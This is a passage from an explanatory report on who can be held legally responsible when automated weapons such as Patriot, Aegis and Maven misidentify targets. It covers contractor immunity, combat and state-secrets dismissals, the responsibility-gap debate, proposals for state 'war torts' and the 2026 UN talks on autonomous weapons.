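The majority reasoned that choosing a design means weighing safety against combat performance, and that Congress had barred lawsuits over such judgements when officials make them. If juries could hold the contractor liable instead, the government would pay through higher prices.

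Because of the third condition, a supplier can protect itself by disclosing a fault. The court explained that without this condition, a supplier would have a reason to keep quiet, since a warning might lose it the contract and silence would carry no penalty. A company meets the condition if it tells the Pentagon that its software often mistakes tractors for tanks in snow and the Pentagon approves the design anyway, but not if it hides those test results. Under this rule, Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons would help it in court, whereas a supplier that behaved as Thales did over Watchkeeper's landings in cloud would be exposed to liability.

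Machine learning may make it harder to meet the first condition, that the government approved a precise specification. The government could approve a drawing of the escape hatch in Boyle, but a trained model has no equivalent of that drawing. If a contract says only that the software must detect vehicles, a victim could argue that officials never approved the feature that failed. Detailed test results, with error rates for stated conditions, might come closest to a precise specification, which gives suppliers another reason to share them with the government.

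### Flight 655 and the Patriot suit

Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped to build Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Congress allows people to sue the government for many kinds of negligence, but not over the combatant activities of its forces "in time of war". The judges held that the fighting in the Gulf counted as war, although Congress had not declared one, and that the exception applied even if the crew had chosen their target poorly.

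The companies won for a related reason. The court reasoned that Congress meant nobody to owe a duty of care to the people American forces fire at, and that suits against the makers would create such a duty. This protection is broader than Boyle's because it doesn't require the maker to have disclosed anything. It therefore weakens makers' incentive to report faults that kill people in battle.

Akiko White, the widow of the Navy pilot whom a Patriot battery killed in 2003, sued Raytheon in 2007, as AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* records. A federal judge in Massachusetts dismissed the case in December 2008, after the government had intervened to argue that a trial would expose state secrets. No court decided whether the Patriot's design was defective. Suits over other weapons have ended in similar ways:

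| Case | Alleged failure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics* (1991) | The frigate Stark's defences, including an automated gun, did not stop two Iraqi missiles | Dismissed because the evidence was secret |
| *Koohi v. United States* (1992) | Aegis and its crew mistook an airliner for a fighter | Dismissed because the claims arose from combat |
| *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft* (1993) | An American Maverick missile hit US Marines in the Gulf War | Dismissed, mainly because the claims arose from combat |
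| *White v. Raytheon* (2008) | Patriot mistook a Navy jet for a missile | Dismissed because the evidence was secret |

To win, White would have needed to show how often Patriot mislabelled aircraft and what Raytheon knew about it, but much of that evidence was classified. Even if the secrecy was justified, it prevented any judge from weighing the failure rate against the need for the weapon.

White could not realistically have sued the government instead. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that service members can't sue the government for injuries that arise from their service, and courts apply the rule to their families too. The reasons include military discipline and the pensions and other benefits that the government pays without proof of fault.

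Britain draws the line elsewhere. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered several deaths in Iraq, including that of a soldier killed when another British tank fired on his by mistake. His family blamed a lack of identification equipment and training. By four votes to three, the court let the claims go to trial. It kept the immunity for decisions in battle but refused to extend it automatically to earlier decisions about equipment and training. The minority feared that judges would end up deciding how to spend the defence budget. That danger is real, but the majority's distinction fits the Patriot accidents well, because the officials who knew about the faults had years to act on them, unlike the crews, who had to decide within seconds.

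### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, it may not be fair to hold anyone responsible. Its programmers may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong target. The commander who sent it out did not choose that target and could not have predicted the choice. Punishing the machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought fighting a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

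Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that operators and commanders of fully autonomous weapons would usually lack the intent or knowledge required for criminal liability, and that immunity would defeat most civil claims. It therefore called for a ban on these weapons.

Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, had already replied in 2013 that people program autonomous weapons and decide to use them. A commander who sends one into a city knowing that it can't tell civilians from fighters has made an unlawful decision, whatever the weapon then does. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller answered Sparrow on moral grounds in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), arguing that the important question is whether the weapon spreads the risks of war fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate its design accordingly.

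Schmitt's reply is strongest when the failure rate is documented. An official who approves a weapon that attacks one wrong target in 100 has accepted that rate and can be asked to justify it, even though he did not choose the victim. Sparrow's argument is stronger for failures that no test had suggested, but it concerns machines with far more autonomy than Patriot or Maven. When systems like these two fail, someone is usually morally responsible, but often no one can be held legally responsible. People made identifiable decisions about the Patriot software and the Minab database, but most of them were not planning an attack, did not intend to harm civilians, and worked for a government that victims can't sue.

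### War torts

In a 2016 article, Crootof proposed holding states liable for "war torts" instead of looking for a criminal. A tort is a wrong for which the law makes somebody pay compensation, often without any crime. Under her proposal, a state would have to pay for serious violations of the law of war caused by its autonomous weapons, even if nobody had acted wilfully. In 2022 she extended the idea to all civilian harm in armed conflict, whether the attack was lawful or not.

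Victims would have to prove only that the state's forces had caused the harm. They would not need the software's logs, the contractor's test results or evidence of the analyst's state of mind, which is a great advantage when a government keeps these secret. Armies would also have a financial reason to lower failure rates. Suppose a force plans 1,000 strikes and expects 1% to hit the wrong building, killing ten people each time. If it owed $200,000 for each death, it would pay $20 million. A check that costs $5,000 per target and halves the errors would cost $5 million and save $10 million in compensation.

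At the rates in the Flight 655 settlement, the United States would owe about $24 million to $29 million for the 157 people killed at Minab. That is roughly 2% of the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract, so compensation on this scale would hardly restrain a rich country unless the money came out of the budget of the programme or command at fault. Such a sum would still be far more than victims can usually expect. A 2019 law allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on voluntary payments for civilian harm across all its operations.

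Critics can object that a fixed price might look like a licence to kill, and that a wartime tribunal would have trouble checking claims from territory the enemy controls. The first objection matters less if payment leaves criminal liability intact, as Crootof intends. The larger obstacle is that states would have to agree to pay for their own accidents, and the countries that carry out the most air strikes have the least reason to agree.

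### The UN talks at the end of 2026

By 2021, governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years, under a 1980 convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. At that year's review conference, they could agree only to endorse principles from 2019, under which humans remain responsible for the use of these weapons at all times, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The principles don't specify which people are responsible or what they are responsible for.

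The next review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can also block the result in 2028.

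Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for a process outside the convention. Willing governments banned anti-personnel mines that way in 1997, without the United States or Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind countries that refused to join, though it might put pressure on them and their suppliers.

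The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with limits on the rest. The drafters will have to decide what "unpredictable" means. If a weapon attacks a wrong target once in 100 uses on average, its users can expect about ten such attacks in 1,000 uses but can't predict which ones they will be. The drafters must also decide whether to include software that only recommends targets, such as Lavender, or Maven as the Pentagon used it in February 2026.
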